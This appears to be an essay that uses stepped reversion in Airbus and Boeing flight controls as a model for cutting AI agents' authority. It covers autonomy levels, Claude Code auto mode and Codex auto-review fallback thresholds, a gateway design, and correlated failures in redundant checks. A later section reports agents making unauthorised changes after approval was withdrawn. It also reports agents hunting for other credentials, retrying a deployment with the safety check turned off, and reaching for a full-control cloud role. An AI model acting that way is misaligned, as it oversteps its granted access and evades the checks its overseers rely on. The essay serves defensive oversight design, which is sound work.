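# Stepped reversion from aircraft flight controls as a model for AI systems that hand control to people

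## How fly-by-wire aircraft give up automation in steps

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick and pedals send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the elevators, ailerons, rudder and other control surfaces. Because equipment sometimes fails, designers gave the computers several modes, from elaborate to very simple. When a failure undermines the elaborate mode, the computers alert the crew and switch to a simpler one, with less automation or less authority for the machine. Engineers call this change a reversion. Pilots can still fly the aircraft in the most basic mode.

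Since the late 1980s, Airbus airliners have been designed to give up automation in steps. AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and sometimes have to pass them to a person, so the people who build and run them face a similar problem of deciding what should happen between full operation and switching the system off. The aircraft design is a natural place to look for an answer, but whether that answer carries over depends on how the aircraft's steps work.

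### What the computers do when nothing has failed

On older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carried the pilot's movements to the hydraulic machinery that moves the control surfaces. This system did not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, flying it too fast or banking it too steeply, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an article in the aviation-safety reference SKYbrary. Concorde replaced the mechanical link with an electrical one but still copied the stick's position onto the surfaces. The bigger change came with the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, identifies it as the first of a generation of aircraft in which computers running high-level rules control every surface.

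A control law is a rule that turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the one that Airbus calls normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor rather than a surface position. Load factor is the lift of the wings divided by the weight of the aircraft, and people on board feel it as g. The computers move the elevators until the sensors register the commanded load factor. If the pilot leaves the stick centred, the computers hold 1 g, and the aircraft stays level through changes of speed and flap setting without further adjustment by the pilot. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe this as an inner loop, in which the fly-by-wire system makes the aircraft do what the stick commands, and an outer loop, in which the pilot decides what to command.

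In normal law, the computers also enforce limits, called protections, whatever the pilot does with the stick. On the A330, SKYbrary's example, they keep the nose between 30 degrees above the horizon and 15 degrees below it. They limit the bank to 67 degrees even with the stick held fully to one side, and if the pilot lets go beyond 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33. Angle-of-attack protection has priority over all the others. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and past a critical angle the wing stalls and loses lift. The computers keep the wing below that angle even with the stick held fully back, so a pilot avoiding another aircraft can pull as hard as necessary without first working out how hard is safe.

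The autopilot runs separately, on two additional computers that send commands to the flight control computers when nobody is steering by hand.

Most failures cause no reversion. The A330 has five flight control computers and the A320 has seven. If the one controlling pitch fails, another takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk on the surfaces. The control law stays the same, so the aircraft has one fewer spare computer but feels no different to the pilot. Reversion happens when a failure removes something the control law needs.

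### The Airbus ladder

Normal law depends above all on information. According to Briere and colleagues, a law with full authority over the control surfaces must use at least two independent sources that agree. The A330 carries three units that measure the aircraft's motion and its speed, altitude and angle of attack. When so many have failed that the computers can no longer compare sources, a limit based on the remaining data could be wrong, and a wrong limit would push the aircraft where the pilot does not want to go. The lower laws therefore use less information and omit the protections that depended on the missing data.

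The table follows SKYbrary's account of the A330. Alternate law has two variants, and the type of failure determines which one applies.

| Mode | Failures that lead there | What goes | What the pilot still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate law 1 | A fault in one elevator, in one air-data unit or in parts of the horizontal stabiliser; loss of a yaw-damper actuator or of the sensors for flap and slat position | The limit on nose attitude; automatic stall protection; in some cases the autopilot | Normal roll control; the limits on load factor and bank; a spoken stall warning |
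| Alternate law 2 | Both engines out; faults in two air-data or two inertial units; faults in all spoilers, in certain ailerons or in the pedal sensors | The bank limit as well, and in some cases all that remained of the high-speed and angle-of-attack protections | Load-factor control in pitch, with its limit; roll control straight from stick to surfaces |
| Direct law | Loss of all three inertial units or all three primary computers; faults in both elevators; both engines out together with the loss of primary computer 1 | Every protection, automatic trim and the autopilot | Surfaces that follow the stick; trim by hand; a stall warning |
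| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | All computed control | A trim wheel for pitch and the pedals for direction |

In alternate law on an Airbus, the stick still commands a load factor in pitch, so the aircraft handles much as before in the middle of its speed range. But a synthetic voice calling "stall" replaces the limit that would have prevented a stall, so a pilot who holds the stick fully back can now stall the aircraft and is responsible for recovering it. Reversion is slightly odd in this respect, because it gives the pilot more authority over the aircraft while removing some of the help in using it.

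Under normal and alternate law, the computers check how the aircraft responds in pitch and keep correcting. Direct law removes this feedback. The elevator angle is the stick deflection multiplied by a factor that depends only on how far the flaps and slats are out. Traverse and colleagues compare the result to flying a conventional aircraft, including the need to trim, which means setting the angle of the horizontal stabiliser by hand so that the pilot need not hold constant pressure on the stick.

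Mechanical backup has a much narrower purpose, which is to let the pilots hold the aircraft level while they restart the flight control computers after a complete loss of power. The trim wheel moves the stabiliser, which raises or lowers the nose, and the pedals move the rudder. The ailerons have no mechanical link because turning the rudder also makes the aircraft roll, and Briere and colleagues explain that this roll is enough for a backup. The same designers expected in 2001 that future aircraft could do without the mechanical parts, and from the A380 onwards Airbus has installed a separate electrical backup instead.

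"Ladder" is a convenient word for this set of modes because they are ordered, but an aircraft can skip rungs on the way down. An A330 that loses both engines goes straight to alternate law 2, and one that loses all three inertial units goes straight to direct law.

### Boeing's three modes

The designers of the Boeing 777 began from a different view of the pilot's authority. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), written by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes envelope limiting, which stops a pilot from passing a limit, from envelope protection, which only deters the pilot. The 777 has envelope protection. If the pilot tries to bank too far, a motor makes the control wheel heavy, but the pilot can overpower it. In Normal mode, three primary flight computers calculate the commands and four electronic units pass them to the actuators. The system changes to Secondary mode when, for example, the aircraft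 loses all its air data. The primary computers then use simplified rules, and the pilot loses envelope protection, the autopilot, yaw damping and several other aids. In Direct mode, the four electronic units bypass the primary computers and take the pilot's commands straight from the controls. This change is automatic if all three primary computers or the data links to them fail, as Flight International also reports, and the crew can also command it with a switch. The aircraft handles much the same in Direct as in Secondary, and the pilots can land it in either. If all electrical power fails, cables to the stabiliser and two of the spoilers let the pilots keep the aircraft straight and level. The 777 loses its autopilot at the first step, whereas an A330 in alternate law may keep it. The 777 pilot's authority stays the same, because the pilot could already exceed the limits in Normal mode,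 but the wheel no longer becomes heavy as a warning.

### The five parts of the design

The Airbus and Boeing systems differ, but both have the same five parts, and each part poses a different problem for anyone building a similar system for AI.

A *trigger* is the measured condition that causes a reversion, such as faults in two air-data units. Engineers chose these conditions long before the flight, and the computers check for them continuously, so nobody on board has to notice the fault or decide whether it is serious enough for a reversion. The 777's switch is an exception because it lets the crew command a reversion on their own judgement.

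The *reversion ladder* is the ordered set of modes from full automation down to the simplest. For each mode, the designers can state which functions work and which do not. The simplest, the *minimal mode*, should remain available when every mode above it has failed. It can be very limited and still do its job. Mechanical backup on the A330, for example, is designed only to hold the aircraft level long enough to restart the computers.

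The *announcement* is whatever informs the crew that the mode has changed. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, a reversion to alternate law on the A330 produces a single chime, an amber light, a text message and changes on the pilots' main displays. The message is only a few characters long, which is enough because the pilots already know what alternate law lacks.

Stepped reversion also depends on the *trained person* who receives control, because every function lost on the way down becomes work for the pilots. According to SKYbrary, pilots must be able to control the aircraft with any or all of the protections gone. Airbus treats this as part of the design. Traverse and colleagues list failure procedures and crew training, along with the hardware and cockpit displays, as things that must fit the way the system fails. Boeing kept the traditional column, wheel and pedals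 in the 777 so that what pilots had learned on earlier aircraft would still apply.

The parts depend on one another. Reliable triggers do little good if the pilot does not learn which limits no longer apply, and even a well-trained pilot cannot use a minimal mode that has failed along with the modes above it.

### Agents, AI-run operations and the question of who is doing the job

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. It takes an action, such as running a program or sending a message, and uses the result to choose its next action. For example, an agent given a bug report might search the code, edit the faulty part, run the tests and submit the change. A programmer would see the change only after the agent submits it.

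An AI-run operation is a larger organisational activity with no natural end, in which AI systems make most of the routine decisions. An online shop's refund desk would be one if AI systems read every claim, checked the order, decided on the refund and paid it, while a few employees handled the exceptions.

A pilot who is flying by hand in normal law is already doing the job. When the aircraft reverts to alternate law, the pilot keeps flying with the same stick but has fewer limits to catch a mistake. The reversion changes the help that the pilot gets. A handover, the transfer of a running task from an AI system to a person, changes who is doing the job. If an agent stops halfway through a bug fix, the programmer who takes over was not editing that file a minute earlier and may not have read it for a year.

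The autopilot disconnecting is the closest thing in the cockpit to a handover. While the autopilot is on, it steers, but the captain remains in command and responsible for the flight. When it disconnects, a pilot has to take the stick at once. The A330's designers treated this as more urgent than the reversion to alternate law. According to the ATSB's summary of the alerts, an autopilot disconnection triggers a sound known as the cavalry charge and a red warning, used for conditions that require immediate action. The reversion triggers an amber caution, used for conditions that the crew should know about but need not act on immediately. The two events can also happen at different times. The ATSB's timeline of Qantas flight 72 in 2008 shows that the first autopilot disconnected 4 minutes and 43 seconds before the control law changed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the Flight Safety Foundation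 reports, the rejection of bad air data caused both events together.

The difference between a change of control law and an autopilot disconnecting also matters for AI systems, but people who talk about AI "degrading gracefully" tend to treat the two as the same. Some uses of AI resemble a control law. A programmer who types her own code while an AI system suggests the next line is like a pilot flying by hand. If the suggestions stop, she keeps typing, more slowly. Agents and AI-run operations are mostly like an autopilot, because the person was supervising or was somewhere else. Other cases fall in between. If the refund desk's AI systems can no longer issue refunds but can still recommend a decision, employees take over part of the job and the AI systems keep the rest.

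Even the handover from an autopilot is relatively easy, because the pilot is already at the controls, has the instruments in front of him, and has trained for the task. These conditions are not guaranteed when the programmer or the employees at the refund desk take over from an AI system.

### Why anyone would borrow it

When part of an airliner's fly-by-wire system fails, the crew loses the functions that the failure has undermined and keeps most of the others. Their manuals list in advance which functions go at each step. This is appealing because other software often handles partial failure worse. It may stop altogether, leaving people with the whole job and no warning, or it may carry on with worse results that nobody notices for a while.

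Knowing the losses in advance probably matters more than the number of steps. Pilots can practise each mode in a simulator. Engineers can analyse each mode, test it on the ground and in flight, and check their design against a numerical target, which for catastrophic failures is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The crew can then learn a lot from a short message, because it refers to something they have already studied. A reversion also need not be an emergency, since the crew may be able to finish the trip and leave the repair to the mechanics. Bartley writes that the 777 can fly for a long time in Secondary mode, although the airline may not send it out on another flight in that condition.

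The service record appears good. By 2006 the fly-by-wire Airbus fleet had flown more than 40 million hours, a record that Traverse and colleagues call satisfactory. But they are Airbus's own engineers, and total flight hours don't show how much stepped reversion contributed to safety. Two flights they mention are more informative. On one, an A320 lost both of its elevator and aileron computers when the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. On the other, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers on an A340. Both aircraft also carried simpler computers of a different type, and the engineers credit that difference with keeping the flight controls available.

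For the refund desk, the equivalent would be a short document written before the AI systems start work. It would list what the systems may still do after each kind of failure and which decisions employees must then make themselves.

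## Cutting an AI agent's authority in steps

Before developers can write such a document for an agent, they have to choose a set of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, based on how much the agent leaves to its user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for the user to accept them | Run the whole task |
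| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over any piece of work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the task, asking for advice and preferences along the way | Pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
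| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice. They show how developers could build an agent at any of the five levels without changing its model, tools or working environment. They also propose that an outside body test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. A change to the model, tools or environment would void the certificate until the developer renewed it. All of this happens before the agent starts a task. Even the test they suggest, which repeats a task with more and more help from a user until the agent succeeds often enough, changes the level only between attempts.

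A reversion ladder also needs rules for moving between levels while a task is running. The rules must set which conditions cause a move, which level the agent goes to, what happens to half-finished work and who may reverse the move. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) criticise autonomy taxonomies, naming the one by Feng and colleagues, for lacking such rules, and propose their own. Their agent has a separate level for each skill. Software lowers the level automatically when reviewers correct too many of the agent's outputs or when its inputs look too unfamiliar, and only a person can authorise raising it. They admit that the correction rate is an unreliable trigger, because it also falls when reviewers stop reading carefully. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, measured the quality of the outputs and did not test whether demotions happen at the right moment.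 *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also includes automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade pushes a reliability measure past its threshold.

The five levels would make awkward steps in any case, because the lower ones demand more from the user. Someone who has spent the afternoon as an observer cannot become a collaborator in a few seconds. Similarly, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that autonomy levels in general describe who decides and who acts, while the failures that critics report come largely from people misunderstanding the situation.

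### What a developer can take away

An agent's authority has several parts, and a developer can reduce each one separately:

- the tools it can use, such as a web browser or a program that restarts servers
- write access, meaning the files, databases and machines that it may change and not just read (*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests permissions as narrow as read-only access to particular rows)
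- the money it may spend
- permission to do things that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only backup
- the time it may work before a person looks at the results
- the actions it may take without approval

Each time an agent's authority is reduced, a person or another system must be able to take over the work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) lists what a system must already have before it can rely less on a language model. The system needs another planner to replace the model's plan, or a checker to check it. The checker must also be accurate. In an older experiment that the paper discusses, GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Adding an approval step that inaccurate would appear to reduce the agent's authority but would change very little.

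### Why the levels do not form a single line

Two settings of an agent's authority often can't be ranked. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) defines authority *A* as contained in authority *B*, written *A* ⪯ *B*, if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect. *B* then permits every request that *A* permits. Suppose that *A* lets an agent edit files but spend nothing, while *B* lets it spend $100 but edit nothing. Neither contains the other, so the ordering is only a partial order. Shajari calls a move from *A* to *B*, which is neither a reduction nor an increase, a lateral reconfiguration.

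Such pairs occur in real products, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox mode determines which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask permission. One user might let Codex only read files but never make it ask. Another might let it edit the project but make it ask before running any command outside a trusted set. Neither agent has less authority than the other, because the first can do less but never has to ask.

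This makes the agent's state much harder to understand. If each of the six parts listed above has three settings, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the longest possible line, in which every step down reduces one part by one setting, contains only 13 of them. A pilot who reads "alternate law" knows roughly what has been lost, but an engineer who reads "combination 412" can't tell from the number what the agent may still do. The practical solution is to name a handful of combinations that form a line and ignore the rest, although a reversion will then sometimes remove authority that the fault did not affect. Aircraft designers did not completely avoid ambiguity either, since the A330's alternate law removes the autopilot only "in some cases", and pilots have to check their displays to see whether they still have it.

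An agent can also be on several levels at once. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that lets an agent install routine updates to software components on its own, but requires a person to approve its plan before it touches the login code. That seems sensible, but anyone asking what level the agent is on has to specify the task.

A lower level is not necessarily safer, either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts autonomy, permitted actions, place of work and containment on four separate scales. It points out that a person supervising a competent system tends to become slow and approve by reflex. A more autonomous system that stops in a well-tested safe state may be the better choice.

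### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a reversion rule that many people now use. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the product's six permission modes. In manual mode, the agent can read files but must ask the user before most other actions. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, does most of the approving instead. File reads and edits inside the project mostly go through without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Written rules immediately allow or block some other actions. The classifier checks nearly all the rest, including most shell commands and network requests, before they run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

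A single blocked action does not cause a reversion. The agent learns that the classifier blocked the action and looks for another way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Any allowed action resets the count toward three, but the count toward twenty continues until it causes a fallback. Users cannot change either limit. The handover is partial because the agent keeps its task and the user takes over only the approvals. It can also be short, because approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode.

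The rule for unattended runs has changed. At launch, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code ended the process when it reached either limit and had no user to ask. Anthropic says that in the current version, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. Anthropic also says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Most of these triggers are therefore probably false alarms, and ending a six-hour job over one can waste hours of work. But an unattended run now has no lower mode to revert to. The classifier still checks each further attempt, though it let some dangerous actions through in Anthropic's own tests.

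Manual mode is a step down from auto mode for most actions, since a person has to approve them. But many users have written rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt, such as every command that starts Python. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules in auto mode and restores them when the user switches to another mode. For a user with one of these broad rules, leaving auto mode adds a prompt to some actions but removes the only check on others, which is Shajari's lateral move. The prompts may not help much, since paid testers in a study that Anthropic commissioned approved most of the dangerous commands planted among those they reviewed.

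Codex has a similar feature, in which a reviewer agent can answer approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews a request, not what the sandbox permits. Codex stops the agent's work on the user's latest message if the reviewer denies three requests in a row or ten of the last fifty it reviewed.

Claude Code counts refusals over the whole session, while Codex counts them over a rolling window of fifty requests. If the reviewer refused every hundredth request, Claude Code would return to manual approval after about two thousand requests, even if the work was going well. Codex would never stop, because no stretch of fifty requests would contain more than one refusal. A rolling window seems better suited to long tasks, since a session total eventually triggers manual approval even when refusals are rare. But a total can catch an agent that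 tries something forbidden once an hour all day.

Both automatic rules have one step. Claude Code also allows a commanded reversion, rather like the switch in the 777. An administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation, and sessions already running in auto mode leave it when the setting arrives. In earlier versions, those sessions stayed in auto mode until they ended.

### Four levels for a cloud-maintenance agent

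As an example of a ladder with more steps, suppose a company uses an agent to maintain the servers behind its website. The agent restarts servers that have crashed, installs security patches, rents more capacity when traffic rises and deletes old backups. It can read monitoring data and logs at every level of the ladder. A small program, the gateway, sits between the agent and the company's cloud account and refuses any request that the current level does not permit.

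| | Full | Reversible | Approval | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for making changes | Restart, patch, resize, edit network settings, delete backups | Restart, patch, resize | Restart, patch, resize | None |
| Machines it may change | All | Test servers, and one production server at a time | Test servers, and one production server at a time | None |
| New spending | $500 a day | $50 a day | $50 a day, with approval for each item | None |
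| Changes that nobody can undo | With approval | None | None | None |
| Longest run without a person checking in | 24 hours | 4 hours | A person sees every change first | No changes to check |
| Approval | For changes that nobody can undo | For any change to the customer database | For every change | The agent can only make suggestions |

No column permits anything that the column to its left forbids, so the levels run in order from most authority to least. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and cloud services, sets out tools, checks and budgets for each level in much the same way, and describes its rule of matching more autonomy with stronger controls as qualitative. The figures in this table are also illustrative. Deciding whether an action is "reversible" takes some judgement too, since restarting a server loses whatever was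 in its memory.

The transition rules say what causes a reversion and where it leads:

- If the gateway refuses three requests in a row, the agent goes to Approval.
- If the monitoring data is more than ten minutes old, the agent goes to Approval, because it can no longer see what its changes do.
- If a change breaks the website and the attempt to undo it fails, the agent goes to Read-only.
- If nobody checks in on time, the agent goes from Full to Reversible, or from Reversible to Read-only.
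- If the company installs a new version of the model, the agent goes to Reversible until the new version passes the usual tests.
- An engineer can order any lower level at any time.

No trigger raises the level. All the reversions except the one for the model upgrade are latched, meaning they stay in force until an engineer ends them. A missed check-in skips Approval because a person who isn't answering messages won't approve requests either. If two triggers occur together, the lower level applies. This rule works only because the levels have a single order from highest to lowest. Otherwise the gateway would have to allow only the actions that both levels permit, which might be a combination nobody had tested.

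These rules let the agent skip levels, as an A330 does when it loses both engines. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes the opposite for the software tools available to agents. Each tool has a trust score, and even a tool whose score collapses must pass through "Monitored" and "Restricted" before the system revokes it. The tool must also spend a minimum time at each level, which gives operators a chance to correct a mistake and prevents rapid switching back and forth. This gradual reduction makes sense if the score is noisy, but much less sense after a failed attempt to undo a change, when every further action could add to the damage.

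The rules also have to cover work already under way. Suppose the agent gets permission at Full to delete a backup, the request waits in a queue, and the agent drops to Reversible before the deletion runs. If the gateway checked the request only when it arrived, the backup would still be deleted. To prevent this, Shajari gives the agent's current authority a version number that goes up by one whenever the authority changes. The gateway includes the current number in each permission it issues and, just before the action takes effect, checks whether that number is still current. If it isn't, the agent must ask again. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading, but the mechanism doesn't depend on trading.

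Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. If the agent is patching ten servers and drops to Read-only during the fourth, the gateway should probably let that patch finish and block the fifth, because a half-patched server may not start again. The designers need to decide in advance, for every tool, whether an action in progress should finish or stop.

### Why the switch has to sit outside the model

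In a simpler design with no gateway, the company would tell the agent its new level in a message and expect it to comply. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested something close to this. Agents built on five models worked through 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while it was still approved and the conditions behind the approval still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed.

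Without a signal, the agents mostly went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, in 34. A timely notice cut these figures to 1, 0 and 10. A tool for checking the approval's status helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after it had changed in 34 of 36 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22.

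These results show that an authority level recorded only in the agent's conversation is only as current as the last message about it. They are not really about disobedience, because in many of the silent runs the agent had no way to find out that it no longer had approval. When the service making the change checked the approval itself, no unauthorised change went through, as the design guarantees. Refusals did not always end the work. In a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet were refused 12 times when they tried to release software to customers. In 11 cases they released it to a test system instead, which their instructions named as the alternative and which they still had permission to use. It is therefore worth telling the agent about its new level as well as enforcing it.

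A limit that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", can also be lost. Claude Code's classifier enforces such limits, but it finds them by rereading the conversation at each check. When a session gets long, the software condenses earlier messages, and the limit may disappear with them. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

An agent may also look for a way around the limit. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials, and another that repeated a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness in pursuing the user's goal. In August 2026 it reported another case from its own offices. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and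 auto mode caught the mismatch. The classifier is not given the agent's explanations because they might persuade it.

The gateway therefore has to be the only route to the cloud account. If the agent can find an engineer's password in a configuration file, it can act at Full whatever level the gateway has recorded. Codex gets some of this protection from the operating system, which enforces the sandbox on the user's machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud company can do the equivalent by giving the agent its own account and changing that account's permissions at each reversion.

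Even a gateway with no gaps enforces only what its rules describe. Manheim and Homewood argue that programmed limits are enough on their own only if designers can formalise every relevant situation in advance, as they can for a fuel-injector pump. Nobody can do that for everything that might go wrong on a company's servers. At the Reversible level, the agent may restart one production server at a time. If it restarts a healthy server every five minutes all night, the gateway will allow every restart because each is within the agent's permissions.

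## Detecting faults by comparing redundant channels

Before any reversion can happen, something has to detect the fault. On an airliner, the flight control computers do much of this by comparing several units that measure the same thing and looking for the one whose reading differs from the rest.

On the A330, three units supply the angle of attack, and the computers read all three values 25 times a second. According to the ATSB, they compare each value with the median, the middle of the three. If one unit differs from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignore its air data for the rest of the flight. For most measurements, they also use the median to fly the aircraft. This is a good defence against a single faulty unit, because the median always lies within the range of the two good values, whatever the third value is.

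The method fails if two units are wrong in the same way. Airbus discovered this on an A340 test flight in December 1991. One angle-of-attack sensor is on the left of the fuselage, and the other two are close together on the right. Both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and because they agreed, the computers rejected the correct one on the left.

Airbus therefore changed the angle-of-attack rule so that the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side. One bad input can shift an average, so if either sensor differed too much from the median, the computers would hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds, the longest that Airbus thought an old value was usable during a manoeuvre. They would then take a fresh average without comparing the sensors again. By then, a fault that lasted would have triggered the one-second rule.

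### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to *Beast in the machine*, a Flight Safety Australia magazine article on the accident, the unit had probably mislabelled its data, so that it sent altitude as angle of attack. It also marked the false angles as valid, because none of its self-tests covered this kind of fault. The other two units worked normally throughout.

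The ATSB used Airbus's simulations to reconstruct what happened next:

1. A spike from unit 1 differed sharply from the median, so the computers held the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, unit 1 was in the middle of another spike, at 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged this with the 2.3 degrees from sensor 2 and got about 26 degrees.
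4. An angle that high would mean a stall. The stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees to push the nose down, and a separate correction used at high speed added another 6.
5. The second spike also ended within a second, so unit 1 remained in use.

For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). Twelve of them had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

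The aircraft's spare computers did not prevent a second dive. Each computer has two channels that check each other and run software written by different teams. In the computer flying the aircraft, the channels had read the spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different elevator positions, so that computer stopped controlling the elevators. Its replacement ran the same algorithm on the same data and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes after the first dive. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels together.

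The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the fault in over 128 million hours of operation of these units. This was the only one to upset an aircraft in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had missed the weakness in the algorithm. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for values that keep jumping. A unit that fails the new check stays rejected for the rest of the flight. Until the new software was ready, crews had instructions to switch off a unit with this fault by hand.

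The original computers detected that unit 1 disagreed with the others, but they handled intermittent disagreement badly. Their one-second test restarted with each spike, much as Claude Code's count of three blocked actions in a row restarts whenever an action is allowed. An AI system that is wrong on one request in fifty would almost never trigger a rule that requires consecutive errors.

### What an AI system could compare

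The simplest comparison is to ask one model the same question several times. Language models generate text partly at random, so the answers can differ. If wrong answers vary more than right ones, the most common answer is probably correct.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, the paper tests for this kind of error by drawing 15 random samples and checking whether they all have the same meaning as that answer. Comparing the samples can't reveal such an error because they all agree. According to the review of earlier work in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), detectors that rely on consistency do worse than chance on these errors.

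Voting among samples can even reduce accuracy on hard questions, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority of five samples is then right only about 32% of the time, and more samples would lower this further.

Using several different models should help, because their errors overlap less. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a panel of different models can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model, even if the individual models are no better. It describes a limit, the "shared-error floor", or the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect those cases. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often the two fail together.

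### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the output that most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is very small.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, the programs ran on a million more, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together about ten times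 as often as independence would predict, and on two inputs, eight failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 models and three programming languages. The expected figure for 1986 in the table comes from applying Knight and Leveson's formula to their published failure rates.

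| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million further tests | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The agents' shared mistakes were mostly in geometry too. One part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs still shared mistakes when they were written in different programming languages or by agents from different companies.

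Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs.

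Both experiments used one small, precisely specified problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to others. They concluded that calculations that assume independent failures can greatly overestimate the reliability of voting, not that voting is useless.

### The cost of a small overlap

If two channels fail independently, each with probability *p* = 0.001, the probability that both fail is *p*² = 0.000001, or one in a million.

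Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both. Call this fraction *β*. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately, so the probability is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001.

The pair is now about a hundred times more likely to fail than the independent calculation predicted, although nine-tenths of each channel's failures are still independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, and adding a third channel does not reduce it if the same cause affects that channel too. The risk from shared failures would fall to one in a million only if no more than one in a thousand of each channel's failures were shared. Such a small overlap is very hard to demonstrate, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues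 that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need.

### How often language models make the same errors

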